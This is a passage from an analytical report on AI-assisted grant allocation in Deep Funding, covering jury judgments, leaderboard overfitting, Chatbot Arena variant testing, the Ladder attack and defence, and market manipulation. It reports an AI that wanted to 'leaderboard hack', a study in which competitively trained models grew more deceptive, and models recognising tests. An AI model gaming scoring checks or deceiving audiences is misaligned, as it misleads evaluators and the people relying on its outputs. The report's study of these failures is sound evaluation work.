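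*The Pairwise Paradigm* argues that the team drew the wrong lesson from the trial run, in which jurors' multiples varied widely. The team responded by requiring explanations and reviewing them, when it could have stopped asking for multiples. Requiring explanations makes careless answers easier to spot, but it also favours people who write well, and a lazy juror can paraphrase the explanation that comes with the AI's suggestion.

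### Ways to get better judgments

The remedy with the most evidence is to stop asking jurors how many times more one project matters than another, though none of that evidence comes from a direct test. Jurors would say only which project matters more, so no single juror could enter a multiple like 999. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, would then calculate the projects' relative weights from how often each one wins. If three-quarters of jurors prefer A to B, A gets three times B's weight.

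The drawback is that the formula turns unanimity into a huge difference. If every juror thinks A is slightly better than B, A wins every time and its estimated weight keeps growing relative to B's. The operators worry about the opposite error, spreading money so evenly that a team gains by splitting its project into several repositories. They kept the multiples in GG24 for that reason, but said a pilot without them would be worth trying.

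Research outside grant funding is divided. *The Pairwise Paradigm* supports simple choices but cites two studies that count against them. In one, language models acting as judges favoured answers with distractions such as excessive enthusiasm when choosing between answers, but not when rating them on a scale. In the other, people's numerical ratings of their own well-being predicted their later actions, such as moving out of a neighbourhood that made them unhappy.

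Collecting more judgments on the largest projects makes sense because errors there misdirect the most money. If a project's weight is off by a fifth, the error moves $7,000 of a $350,000 pot when the project's share is 10 percent, and $70 when it is 0.1 percent. Verdict collects these extra judgments by asking jurors for their top three. However, it sorted the list by estimated value, and one juror noticed that projects near the top got extra attention, so an early estimate can influence which projects the jury examines.

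*The Pairwise Paradigm* proposes choosing pairs by uncertainty instead. The software would tally the votes for each pair and show jurors the pairs with few or evenly split votes. The essay suggests that ten votes per project might be enough, which would be 980 for GG24, but calls the figure speculative. It also warns that early voters could influence which pairs later jurors see.

The evidence on training jurors is thin. Niemerg thinks Mehta's live sessions produced the best data, and maintainers did need coaching to use the software. But nobody has compared coached and uncoached jurors on the same questions, and a coach who also runs the programme and sits on its committee may pass on his own views. Asking jurors to think longer probably won't help. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* found no link between the time jurors spent on core projects and the multiples they gave, and little sign that slower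 jurors reached different verdicts. It inferred those times from the gaps between votes, which include typing and interruptions. *The Pairwise Paradigm* recommends about 30 seconds per pair, but the median juror took 2.8 minutes over core projects and 1.3 over dependencies, so the data are weak evidence about decisions that quick.

Paying jurors would address the shortage most directly, but neither round tried it. *The Pairwise Paradigm* warns that payment takes money from the projects and attracts people who care only about the fee, and prefers rewards that build a juror's reputation. Much would depend on what the fund paid for, since a flat fee rewards speed. In notes, Gasquez mentions judging jurors by how close they come to the final result, but warns that this favours average opinions. In Verdict, it would also favour copying the AI, because every juror can see the AI's suggestion and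 expect others to follow it.

Niemerg would require at least one person from each of the 98 projects to finish the judging questions before the project could receive money. That would produce 980 comparisons, nearly five times what GG24 had collected, from people who know the software well. It would also fill the jury with applicants, each of whom gains when a rival's weight falls.

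## Does the winner stay the best on new cases?

Even an unbiased jury can judge only a limited number of cases, and the entry that fits them best may win by luck. Suppose 30 builders enter equally good models, each of which picks the same project as the juror 60 percent of the time. The organisers rank them on 221 judgments, as many as Deep Funding held out in its trial run. Each model's score then varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 221), or 3.3 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent scores is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 67 percent on these judgments and drop back to 60 percent on new cases.

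The winner's score in this example is too high even though nobody cheated or tuned a model. Holding the judgments back stops builders from fitting their models to them, but it doesn't correct the score, because the organisers still use those judgments to choose among 30 entries. To measure how good the winner is, they need judgments that played no part in the choice.

This matters most when a fund compares the winner with some other way of dividing the money. If an expert's own weights would match jurors 64 percent of the time in the long run, they are better than any of the 30 models, but on the same 221 judgments they would still score lower than the top model about three times in four.

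Real entries are less independent than this, because builders use the same data and often the same underlying AI. If the correlation between any two models' results is *ρ*, the winner's undeserved lead is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). It falls from 6.7 points to 4.8 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 2.1 at 0.9. Shared luck moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it can still make all the models look a few points better or worse than they are.

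Now suppose that one model is right 65 percent of the time and the other 29 are right 60 percent of the time. With 221 judgments and independent errors, the better model would come first about one time in three. That is ten times its chance in a random draw, but the fund would still usually pick the wrong model. With 1,000 judgments, it would pick the right one 86 percent of the time.

The number of judgments needed to rank two models grows with the inverse square of the gap in their accuracy. If one model is right 65 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and their errors are independent, the organisers need about 500 judgments for a 95 percent chance of ranking them correctly. If the gap is a single point, they need about 13,000. A correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors would halve both numbers.

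### Why Kaggle's scores mostly hold up

Machine-learning contests seem to produce fewer false winners than this arithmetic might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification contests on Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Kaggle normally splits the test cases at random into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part for the final ranking. If entrants were merely fitting the public cases, their public scores would keep rising while their private scores did not improve.

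Public and private scores mostly rose together. In 29 of 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between them was within about two points. Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of entries, which had the most opportunity to overfit, and found a gap of about one point at most in the four contests with the most submissions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of the site's first 15 years, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

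A small change in scores can still change the ranking when contestants are close. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data that drew almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had semi-automatically tuned its settings to raise its public score, and it finished eighth in the final ranking. Researchers later tested that ranking with the bootstrap, which redraws the test cases at random many times and recalculates the ranking each time. First place was secure, but second and third could have swapped. A grant fund could run the same check on its jury's judgments before it announces a winner, at almost no cost.

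Large test sets protect most of these contests from overrating the winner, because the number of cases matters much more than the number of entries. The busiest of the 34 contests received 35,247 submissions and scored them on 249,344 public cases. Even if every submission had been an independent model that was right 60 percent of the time, the best score would have been only 0.4 percentage points too high.

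The five exceptions look more like a grant jury. One had 90 public test cases, and two others had 100 and 209 private ones. In the fourth, the organisers hadn't split the cases at random. The fifth had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so many of them contained much the same information.

Having only a few dozen jurors causes the same trouble. If 37 people made the 221 held-out judgments, about six each, and a model's results on cases from the same juror have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the 221 judgments carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. The lucky winner's lead in the first example then grows from 6.7 points to 9.5. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting. They leave open whether contests to predict quantities, such as funding weights, do worse than the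 classification contests they studied.

*MS MARCO* (2021) gives an example of a small final test making a ranking less certain. The organisers of this benchmark for search programs ranked entries publicly on 5,793 queries, then tested them on 45 private ones. On the private queries, the public leader's expected rank was third or fourth, depending on the scoring formula, and its likely ranks covered a wider range than on the public queries.

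### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27 variants

The website Chatbot Arena is closer to Deep Funding than most Kaggle contests are, because its scores come from people's opinions. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model there and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

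Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected top score by about 50 points.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any company may test variants, and that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between them. It puts the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company still gains by publishing the higher score of two identical copies.

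If those margins, about 21 points either way, are ordinary 95 percent margins, a rough independent estimate is that the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. That is nearly twice the operators' figure and less than half the simulation's. The simulated variants differed in real quality, so part of their 50 points is a genuine improvement, and the operators are right that a good ranking should help a company find its best model. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters models on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product.

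A model can also learn the voters' tastes. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on conversations from the site, its win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI, not people, judged the answers. But in April 2025 its operators said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised the Llama 4 variant on their leaderboard for human preference. They then added the public version separately.

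The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, companies may still test several variants privately. But if they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. A company that wants a score listed before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model and the released model are identical. Arena has not adopted the paper's stricter proposals, which were to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three.

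Votes cast after the winner is chosen remove the effect of luck because they played no part in the choice. Arena's visitors supply thousands of these votes for free. A grant fund would have to ask its jurors for more judgments, which can take up to 20 minutes per question, or set aside some of their judgments until it has picked a winner.

### What happened to Deep Funding's leaders

In the trial run, the entrant kwachunling built a graph neural network, a model that works out each repository's score partly from the repositories that jurors compared it with. The model reached the top ten on the public leaderboard but earned no points on the held-out data. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, kwachunling concludes that it had overfitted. That is plausible, because the network's second layer alone had 1,024 adjustable weights and the training file had only 407 comparisons. But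 if 30 entries are about equally good, each has a one-in-three chance of reaching the public top ten, so bad luck on the held-out data could also explain the fall.

The team that joined with five hours left and took first place used ridge regression, which fits scores to the jurors' multiples but pulls extreme scores towards the average. By then the organisers had merged the public test data into the training file, so entrants could raise their leaderboard scores by fitting answers they could already see. The team also tried removing inconsistent jurors and adjusting for how often each repository appeared, but both changes did worse in its own tests. A reviewer of the write-ups later said the team "didn't achieve great results".

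Simple fits did well compared with elaborate models. duemelin's 45 fitted weights earned a final score, though only 0.004. Gasquez reports that a plain fit to the training comparisons would have placed in the top three, while his models based on GitHub statistics and text analysis generalised poorly. With so few judgments, a complicated model can more easily fit the noise.

Gasquez's other entry is the most encouraging result of the trial. It used comparisons he collected from nine language models, with no training on the jury's answers, and held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest. Training therefore couldn't have fitted the entry to those answers, although Gasquez could still choose between versions by their public scores. He also tried several final adjustments, such as smoothing the weights and asking AI models to revise them as experts, but only blending several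 tables improved his score on the final leaderboard.

The five-hour team also complained about how the organisers had split the data. The rules called for dividing each juror's judgments in fixed proportions, with two-thirds going to the training and public sets. One juror had eight judgments in the training file and two in the test data, and another's were split about evenly. The team didn't allege tampering but thought the organisers should rule out any suspicion of it. If each judgment had a two-thirds chance of going to the training and public sets, at least eight of ten would land there about three times in ten, so the splits look like chance, but they don't match the fixed proportions in the rules.

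A bigger weakness is that the rules put different judgments from the same jurors in the training data and the held-out data. A model could do well by learning the habits of a few dozen jurors, and then do badly when the next round brought in others.

#### The GG24 contest

The GG24 contest scored entries by adding up the absolute differences between their weights and the jury's. Half of that total is the share of the money an entry would send to the wrong place, by the jury's standard. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, an entrant called Achankun reports reducing an initial error of 0.43 to 0.26 over about three months.

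On 3 June 2026 the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. Achankun copied them, gave the other 48 almost no weight, and took first place with an error of about 0.00000000005, concluding that "the best model is the jury itself". A slightly different version, with an error of 0.0000000001, had ranked only seventh, so at least six other entries must have matched the published weights almost exactly.

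Copying the weights was a sensible use of data the organisers had published, but the top of the leaderboard no longer distinguished good models from bad ones. Achankun's table would leave 48 projects, nearly half of them all, with practically no money. Another entrant, Ash, estimated that 39 of those 48 deserve about a fifth of the total. If Ash is right, the table would misdirect at least $70,000 of a $350,000 pot.

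The contest closed on 19 June 2026. Afterwards wizofoz09, who was in third place, wrote that they were still looking forward to the final results. As of early December no final ranking seems to be public, so there is no way yet to check whether the public leaders stayed ahead.

Some entrants roughly estimated how their models would do on new repositories by leaving out one repository at a time, refitting the model to the rest, and measuring the error on the one left out. Ash's version 404 fitted the 50 published weights closely but had an error of about 0.30 on this test. Version 406 had an error of 0.24, and i-anasop's model had 0.48. At those error rates, the models would misdirect between 12 and 24 percent of the money on unfamiliar repositories. Ash had tried hundreds of versions by then, so even the 0.24 may be partly luck.

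Entrants needed their own models mainly for the 39 repositories that jurors had not compared. The organisers later released 171 comparisons covering the other 59. When Ash fitted weights to these comparisons with the Huber loss, the result reproduced the 50 published weights with an error of only 0.0064. Ash submitted three tables that differed mostly in how they treated the 39 repositories, giving them between 19 and 24.5 percent of the total weight. Submitting three tables was a reasonable hedge, but it also gave Ash three chances to score well by luck.

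### Choosing answers or choosing a model

Entrants uploaded tables of weights, so the contests could show which table came closest to the jury's judgments but not how well the method behind it would work on projects outside the table. The methods often relied on manual work by the people who built them. Ash reviewed the 39 uncovered repositories by hand. Stuffer, a prizewinner in the trial run, kept a human in the loop, and one reviewer called the result practical but "not very generalizable".

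The prizes did little to change this. Judges gave write-ups extra points for reproducible code, but the organisers didn't require it. Niemerg's trial entry, which gave a language model a separate persona for each juror, was closer to something a fund could reuse. One reviewer thought it much more generalisable than training on a small set of jury data. It received a special prize of $500, while the five best write-ups received $2,000 each.

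*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* notes that the operators could have run the GG23 models again in GG24 if builders had submitted bots instead of tables. With runnable models, organisers could also set a harder test by having builders hand in their code before applications opened, when they couldn't yet have studied the cases. Metaculus gets a similar benefit in its bot tournaments by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Achankun's final program would fail the harder test immediately, because it gives the same tiny weight to every repository missing from the jury's file.

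Evidence about a model could also build up over time if the model stayed unchanged and faced 221 new judgments each round. After five rounds, or 1,105 judgments, a model that is right 65 percent of the time would have a nearly nine in ten chance of beating 29 rivals that are right 60 percent of the time. But AI is improving so quickly that few builders would leave a model unchanged for that long, and a heavily revised model needs new evidence.

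The same code may be less accurate on new cases that differ from the old ones. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that such differences are a more pressing problem than repeated use of the same test cases. Ash ran into this problem in GG24, where an early table anchored to the trial run's data had an error of 0.70, which would have misdirected 35 percent of the money. The error arose partly because many of the new repositories had no useful comparisons from the trial. A fund could look for this problem by sending its jury some of the applicants that least resemble earlier ones, but it would still need a random spot check to estimate the overall error.

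Bots would also be harder to maintain than tables. Many would depend on commercial language models that their makers update or withdraw, so the organisers would have to record the version they tested and retest when the model changed. Gasquez warns that even a few hundred comparisons with several language models are not cheap.

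## Does competition reward gaming the check?

Some builders overfit on purpose, because learning the scored answers can be easier than building a model that predicts them. A public leaderboard makes this possible because every score depends on the jury's hidden judgments, and a builder who submits often enough can infer those judgments from the scores.

Suppose a contest scores entries on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the jury preferred project A to project B. A builder submits a table of answers, changes one and submits it again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, the leaderboard doesn't use that case. With 200 cases, the builder can learn every answer the leaderboard uses in 201 submissions, the original table plus one change per case.

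*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that can work with far fewer submissions than cases. The attacker submits sets of random answers, keeps those that get more than half right, and then gives each case the answer that most of the kept sets give. On 200 cases, each kept set is right about 53 percent of the time, but the sets' errors are unrelated, so a majority vote adds up their small advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined set gets 65 percent of the scored cases right after 100 submissions and 81 percent after 500, though it still gets only half of any new cases right.

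The attacker's undeserved lead grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of scored cases, so a small jury is easier to attack than a large test set. Organisers often limit submissions and round scores, but rounding stops this attack only if it is coarser than about 1/√*n*. For 200 cases, that means rounding to the nearest seven percentage points, which would also hide most of the real differences between honest entries.

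### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to publish a team's new error only when it is lower than the team's best published error by more than a set margin. The leaderboard then shows the new error, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old one again. An attacker who submits random tables will usually see the same number as before and learn only that the latest table wasn't clearly better. With a margin of 0.05, the published error can improve only about 20 times between 1 and 0, however many tables the attacker tries.

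The Ladder guarantees that the published error will probably be close to the true error of the team's best entry, whatever strategy the team uses. For *k* submissions and a test set of *n* examples, the gap is at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, thousands of extra submissions increase this limit only slightly. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee a gap much smaller than √(log *k*/*n*).

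The guarantee is very weak for a test as small as a grant jury's. For 200 cases and 100 submissions, the formula gives 95 percent confidence only that the published error is within about 0.57 of the true error. That margin is useless, because tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5. With 4,000 cases, the margin is about 0.2.

The Ladder did much better than this in tests. Blum and Hardt attacked a simulated leaderboard that used 4,000 of 12,000 random answers. An ordinary leaderboard soon made the attacker look far better than chance, while the Ladder's error was no larger than luck alone would produce. They also recalculated the rankings of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, and no team in the top ten moved more than two places. But that contest had 3,600 public cases, and with 200, honest builders would often see no change after a real improvement.

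The simplest version of the Ladder tracks each team separately, so it assumes nobody has two accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Someone with ten accounts could therefore force the organisers to collect about ten times as many judgments. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each new entry with every place on the leaderboard, regardless of who submitted it.

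### The Omniacs entries

Extra accounts were an issue in Deep Funding's trial run. One reviewer noted that a team called Omniacs.DAO had tried creating dummy accounts, but didn't think the accounts had directly helped its scores. The team had come second in Gitcoin's GG23 contest and was unusually open about gaming the later contests.

The data, jurors, scoring formula and deadlines kept changing during the trial run. One entrant, Omniacs, gave up on building an ordinary model and deliberately overfit the public leaderboard, which it considered the only fairly stable guide. Omniacs reports in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that this earned it sixth place on the final leaderboard.

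Held-out data would defeat Blum and Hardt's attack, because the hidden answers there are unrelated to each other. It is likely to protect Deep Funding less against this strategy, because Deep Funding's public and held-out judgments compare the same 45 repositories and came from the same jurors. Weights that fit the public judgments are therefore likely to fit many of the held-out ones too.

The GG24 Deep Funding round had separate contests for the weights of core projects (Level I), originality scores (Level II) and the weights of dependencies (Level III). One team bought subscriptions to ChatGPT and Grok and let them direct its search. The team writes in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the AI wanted to "leaderboard hack a bit, and we didn't stop it".

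In the Level I contest, the team Omniacs began with a table of weights that had an error of 0.3626. It then accidentally submitted a version with some weights missing, which scored surprisingly well. The team next deliberately kept the weights of about 69 repositories and left the other 29 or so blank, which cut the error to 0.3275. Raising the weights of eight language and security libraries by 20 percent cut it further, to 0.3263. Leaving repositories blank produced 97 percent of the total improvement.

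The public leaderboard probably had no judgments on many minor projects and treated their correct weight as zero. The weights behind it, which the organisers released later, covered only 50 of the 98 repositories. The Omniacs team probably mistook this gap for the jury's opinion when it concluded that the jury dislikes spreading money over minor projects.

In the originality contest, the team submitted random scores, then tables of all zeros, all ones and all halves. This revealed enough about the scoring formula for it to reach a top score by giving every project 0.76. If the formula was the average squared error, two of those tables would have been enough to find the best constant. Let *f*(0) be the error of the all-zeros table and *f*(1) the error of the all-ones table. The jury's average score is then

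(1 + *f*(0) − *f*(1)) / 2.

If the two errors were 0.60 and 0.08, for example, the target values would average 0.76, which is the constant guess with the smallest squared error. Omniacs doesn't give the formula, but it found that quadratic models predicted its scores much better than linear models, as they would if the errors were squared.

A table that gives every project 0.76 does not help decide which projects are more original. It still reached the top, which suggests either that the other entries were poor or that the jury had judged too few projects to tell the entries apart. Omniacs later improved on it by fitting a regression to its own past submissions and blending its two best tables.

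Omniacs was first in Level I and third in Level II when it wrote up its work. Its Level I table must have lost first place once other entrants copied the released weights. Without a final ranking, there is no public record of how either entry did on the held-out judgments.

### Cheating or compliance?

A builder who is asked to predict the jury's opinion and learns it from the leaderboard has arguably done what the contest required. Deep Funding's reviewers disagreed about this in the trial run. One criticised an entrant for trying to do better than the jurors, because the purpose was to mimic their decisions at scale. Another thought that Niemerg's entry, which simulated each juror, was gaming the system, because the goal was a model that calculates weights. The committee gave Omniacs one of its $2,000 write-up prizes, although one reviewer was reluctant because the team had admitted to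 the "sin" of overfitting.

Other organisers are stricter. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*, for a contest between game-playing AI agents, lists "hidden-test overfitting via hardcoding" as a reason for disqualification. The rule is easier to apply in that contest because organisers can run an agent on new test cases and see how well it plays.

For a grant fund, the builder's intentions matter less than whether the result holds for cases outside the leaderboard. By that standard, the Omniacs entry in the trial run was largely legitimate, since it did well on held-out judgments. The constant of 0.76 describes the jury accurately but is nearly useless. Leaving 29 projects blank is the clearest case of gaming, because the entry would probably fail as soon as jurors judged those projects.

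The public knows about this mainly because Deep Funding required entrants to explain their methods to win a prize. Without that rule, Omniacs would have had little reason to reveal what it had done, and the organisers might have mistaken its Level I table for a real finding about the jury's preferences.

#### The weights in the jury's own software

An entrant can also exploit how the jury works. In the dependency contest, i-anasop noticed that the jury software filled in AI-generated weights before maintainers saw the table. The entrant reasoned in a write-up that most jurors "probably edit only a few values", and so used the pre-filled weights as the main guide. That was a good guess, since maintainers usually changed no more than a tenth of the entries.

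The public leaderboard used maintainers' weights for three projects. The unedited AI table had a total error of 1.037 against those weights, or about 0.35 per project. Maintainers had therefore moved about 17 percent of the weight, more than the small number of corrections might suggest. But someone who knew nothing about the software and copied the table would still have put 83 percent of the money where the maintainers wanted it.

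More elaborate methods had trouble improving on this. Omniacs ended its Level III search at 0.3428, hardly better than the unedited table. Another entrant trained a model on 45 features, and the pre-filled ranks and weights accounted for about three-quarters of its predictive power. The entrant's reported average errors suggest the model was off by roughly 0.63 per project on projects it wasn't trained on, which is worse than copying the table.

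Copying the pre-filled table broke no rule and predicted the jury well, but a fund that rewards copying pays builders for answers its own AI suggested. The organisers could avoid this by scoring the table as an entry and giving prizes only for improvements on it.

### The recidivism challenge

Entrants can also game a contest's scoring formula, even if its data are sound. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a Recidivism Forecasting Challenge with $723,000 in prizes. It used the records of about 26,000 people released on parole from Georgia prisons between 2013 and 2015. Entrants trained their models on the records of 70 percent of these people, then forecast the probability that each of the others would be arrested for a new crime in each of the first three years after release.

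NIJ measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. It also gave prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and racially fair, using the index

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black people − FPR for white people|).

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the model had labelled as likely to be arrested. For NIJ, "likely" meant a forecast chance of at least 50 percent. NIJ wanted to penalise models that wrongly labelled one group more often than the other.

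An entrant could get a perfect fairness score by keeping every forecast below 50 percent. Both false positive rates would then be zero, so there would be no difference between them. This reduced accuracy only slightly, because only about 29 percent of people were arrested in the first year and few had a forecast above 50 percent anyway.

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.190 and a gap of two percentage points between the false positive rates. Its index is 0.810 × 0.98, or 0.794. If a tenth of the people have a true risk of 60 percent and the entrant lowers the forecasts for them to 49 percent, the Brier score rises only to about 0.191, but the index rises to 0.809 because the gap closes.

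Mohler and Porter (2021) tested this trick in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*. It did at least as well as more sophisticated methods of balancing the two groups.

The altered forecasts are no fairer in use. Suppose a model gives Black parolees a 45 percent risk and white parolees with the same true risk 30 percent. It gets a perfect fairness score because nobody reaches 50. But a parole office that can closely supervise only the riskiest fifth of people would rank them by forecast and pick the Black parolees ahead of equally risky white parolees. NIJ's index measured fairness at only one cut-off, which may not be the one an agency uses. A grant fund that added a similar fairness term, such as equal treatment of small and large projects, would have to test it against the way the fund pays out money.

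### How large would a penalty have to be?

A fund could try to deter gaming by punishing the builders it catches. Suppose it checks 2 percent of cases at random, and a builder can gain an amount *G* by giving a false answer in one of them, perhaps to help a friend's project. If the fund doesn't check that case, the builder keeps *G*. If it does, the builder gets nothing and pays a penalty *P*. Cheating loses money on average only if

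0.02 × *P* > 0.98 × *G*,

so the penalty must be more than 49 times the gain. To deter someone who could gain $10,000, the fund would have to threaten a penalty of over $490,000, which is more than the whole GG24 pot. At the rate in Buterin's essay, one check in 10,000 cases, the penalty would have to be 9,999 times the gain. An anonymous entrant who has staked nothing can lose only a prize.

Widespread cheating is easier to deter than a single false answer. If a builder gives 100 false answers and the fund checks each with a 2 percent chance, the chance that it checks at least one is 87 percent. If one discovery cancels all the gains, an additional penalty of about 15 percent of those gains is enough to remove the expected profit. Random checks therefore protect a fund fairly well against a model that cheats throughout, but poorly against one that cheats only on a single valuable project.

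These calculations assume that a check always recognises a false answer and never flags an honest one. Deep Funding's jurors often disagreed with each other, so a model that disagrees with a juror has usually done nothing wrong. Penalties of 49 times the gain would scare away honest builders long before they deterred a careful cheat. A fund would do better to check more of the cases where the most money is at stake, since if it checks 20 percent of them, the penalty needs to be only four times the gain. It can also pay outsiders to look for faults.

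The checks must also be unpredictable. If builders know which 2 percent of cases the fund will check, they can answer those honestly and cheat on the rest, and no penalty will deter them. In the design by Yeung and colleagues, the jury looks at projects whose prices are volatile or show signs of manipulation. That is a sensible way to catch clumsy cheats, but careful ones can avoid looking suspicious. If the fund spends half of its 2 percent checking budget on suspicious cases, careful cheats have only a 1 percent chance of being checked, and the penalty needed to deter them rises to 99 times the gain.

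Builders can find out which cases count even if nobody tells them. The dependency contest covered 83 projects, but its public leaderboard scored only three. The entrant i-anasop found that changing the weights for the other 80 had no effect on the score. Once the organisers released weights for three projects, Ash worked out that the leaderboard score was the total error on those three, divided by three. Organisers could make this harder by scoring a different random sample for each submission, but the scores would be noisier and repeated submissions would leak more judgments.

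### AI models under competition

So far the builders have mostly chosen to game the test themselves. Training a model to win can also make it more deceptive without anyone asking for that. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method, whose results appear below, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

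They compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and had GPT-4o look for harmful content.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over 50% | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
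| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Harm rose in five of these six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. The audience could not check such claims, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from making them.

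The increases were mostly small in absolute terms, and they didn't closely follow competitive success. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. The models were far weaker than current ones and were trained on feedback from a simulated audience. But real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

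Deep Funding's builders submit numbers, so their models can't persuade the jury with false claims. The risk would be greater if jurors chose between models by reading their explanations. It already exists with grant applicants, who could use AI to write project descriptions that appeal to jurors or to the models that assess them.

If builders submitted working models instead of tables, spot checks might still miss deception, because models can now often recognise a test.

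## Can someone with a stake buy the result?

An applicant in a grant market can buy her own project's token until its price, and with it her share of the money, is as high as she wants. She doesn't have to fool a model or win over a juror. Deep Funding's operators say this helps the market. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they call a project that inflates its own price "extra profit for traders", who can bet against it and collect when the jury's judgments come in.

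Economic theory gives them some support. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader cares about the price itself as well as about profit. The other traders don't know exactly what price she wants, but they know what to expect on average and allow for it, so her average bias has no effect. More uncertainty about her target can make prices more accurate, because informed traders then profit more, which gives people a reason to become informed.

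The model suits a grant market in one way, since everybody can guess that an applicant wants a higher price. But in most prediction markets the price is only a forecast, while in Deep Funding it also determines how $350,000 is divided. An applicant who trades to raise her own price can therefore gain more in grant money than she loses on the trades. Gasquez suggests in his notes that this might be worth doing, and that the temptation would be greatest at the last minute.

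### What an attack costs

The cost is easy to work out for a market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. To raise a token's price from *p* to *r*, a trader pays

*b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)),

where the organiser chooses *b*. The larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price. Deep Funding's market maker uses a different formula, so the figures below show only the rough size of the problem there.

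Suppose *b* is 1,000 and a project's UP token, which pays its originality score in dollars, trades at 0.5. The project pushes the price to 0.9, which costs $1,609 and buys 2,197 tokens. If 0.5 was the right forecast of the jury's score, the tokens will bring in about $1,099, so the project expects to lose $511. This loss is *b* times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the false price is from the right one:

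*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

If the project's weight entitles it to $35,000 before the split with its dependencies, it keeps $17,500 at a score of 0.5 and $31,500 at 0.9. The $511 it paid to raise its score therefore brings in an extra $14,000.

The organiser could make the market deeper. With *b* at 27,400, the project would lose as much as it gained by pushing the price to 0.9, but the organiser would have to risk up to $19,000 on this one score. A smaller push would still be profitable. If the project pushed the price to 0.74, it would lose about $3,600 and gain $8,400. For small pushes, the gain grows in proportion to the push, but the loss grows roughly with its square. So if nobody trades against the project, some push will be profitable however deep the market is.

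In the first example, a rival trader who knows that 0.5 is right can push the price back down. She ties up $588 and expects to make $511, which is what the project loses. If the project tries again, she can take another $511. If she corrects every push before the market closes, the project loses money each time and gets no extra grant. But $14,000 would pay for 27 pushes, and the project gets the extra grant if nobody corrects the last one before the market closes.

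The profit from correcting a price can also be too small to interest anyone. In a market that divides the money among all 98 core projects, with *b* at 10,000, the organiser would have to set aside about $46,000, close to the $44,000 of liquidity in the trial market. Someone could then spend $104 to raise a project's share from the 3 percent it deserves to 4 percent.

| Push | *b* | Money spent | Expected loss | Extra grant |
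|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality from 0.5 to 0.9 | 1,000 | $1,609 | $511 | $14,000 |
| Originality from 0.5 to 0.74 | 27,400 | $17,900 | $3,600 | $8,400 |
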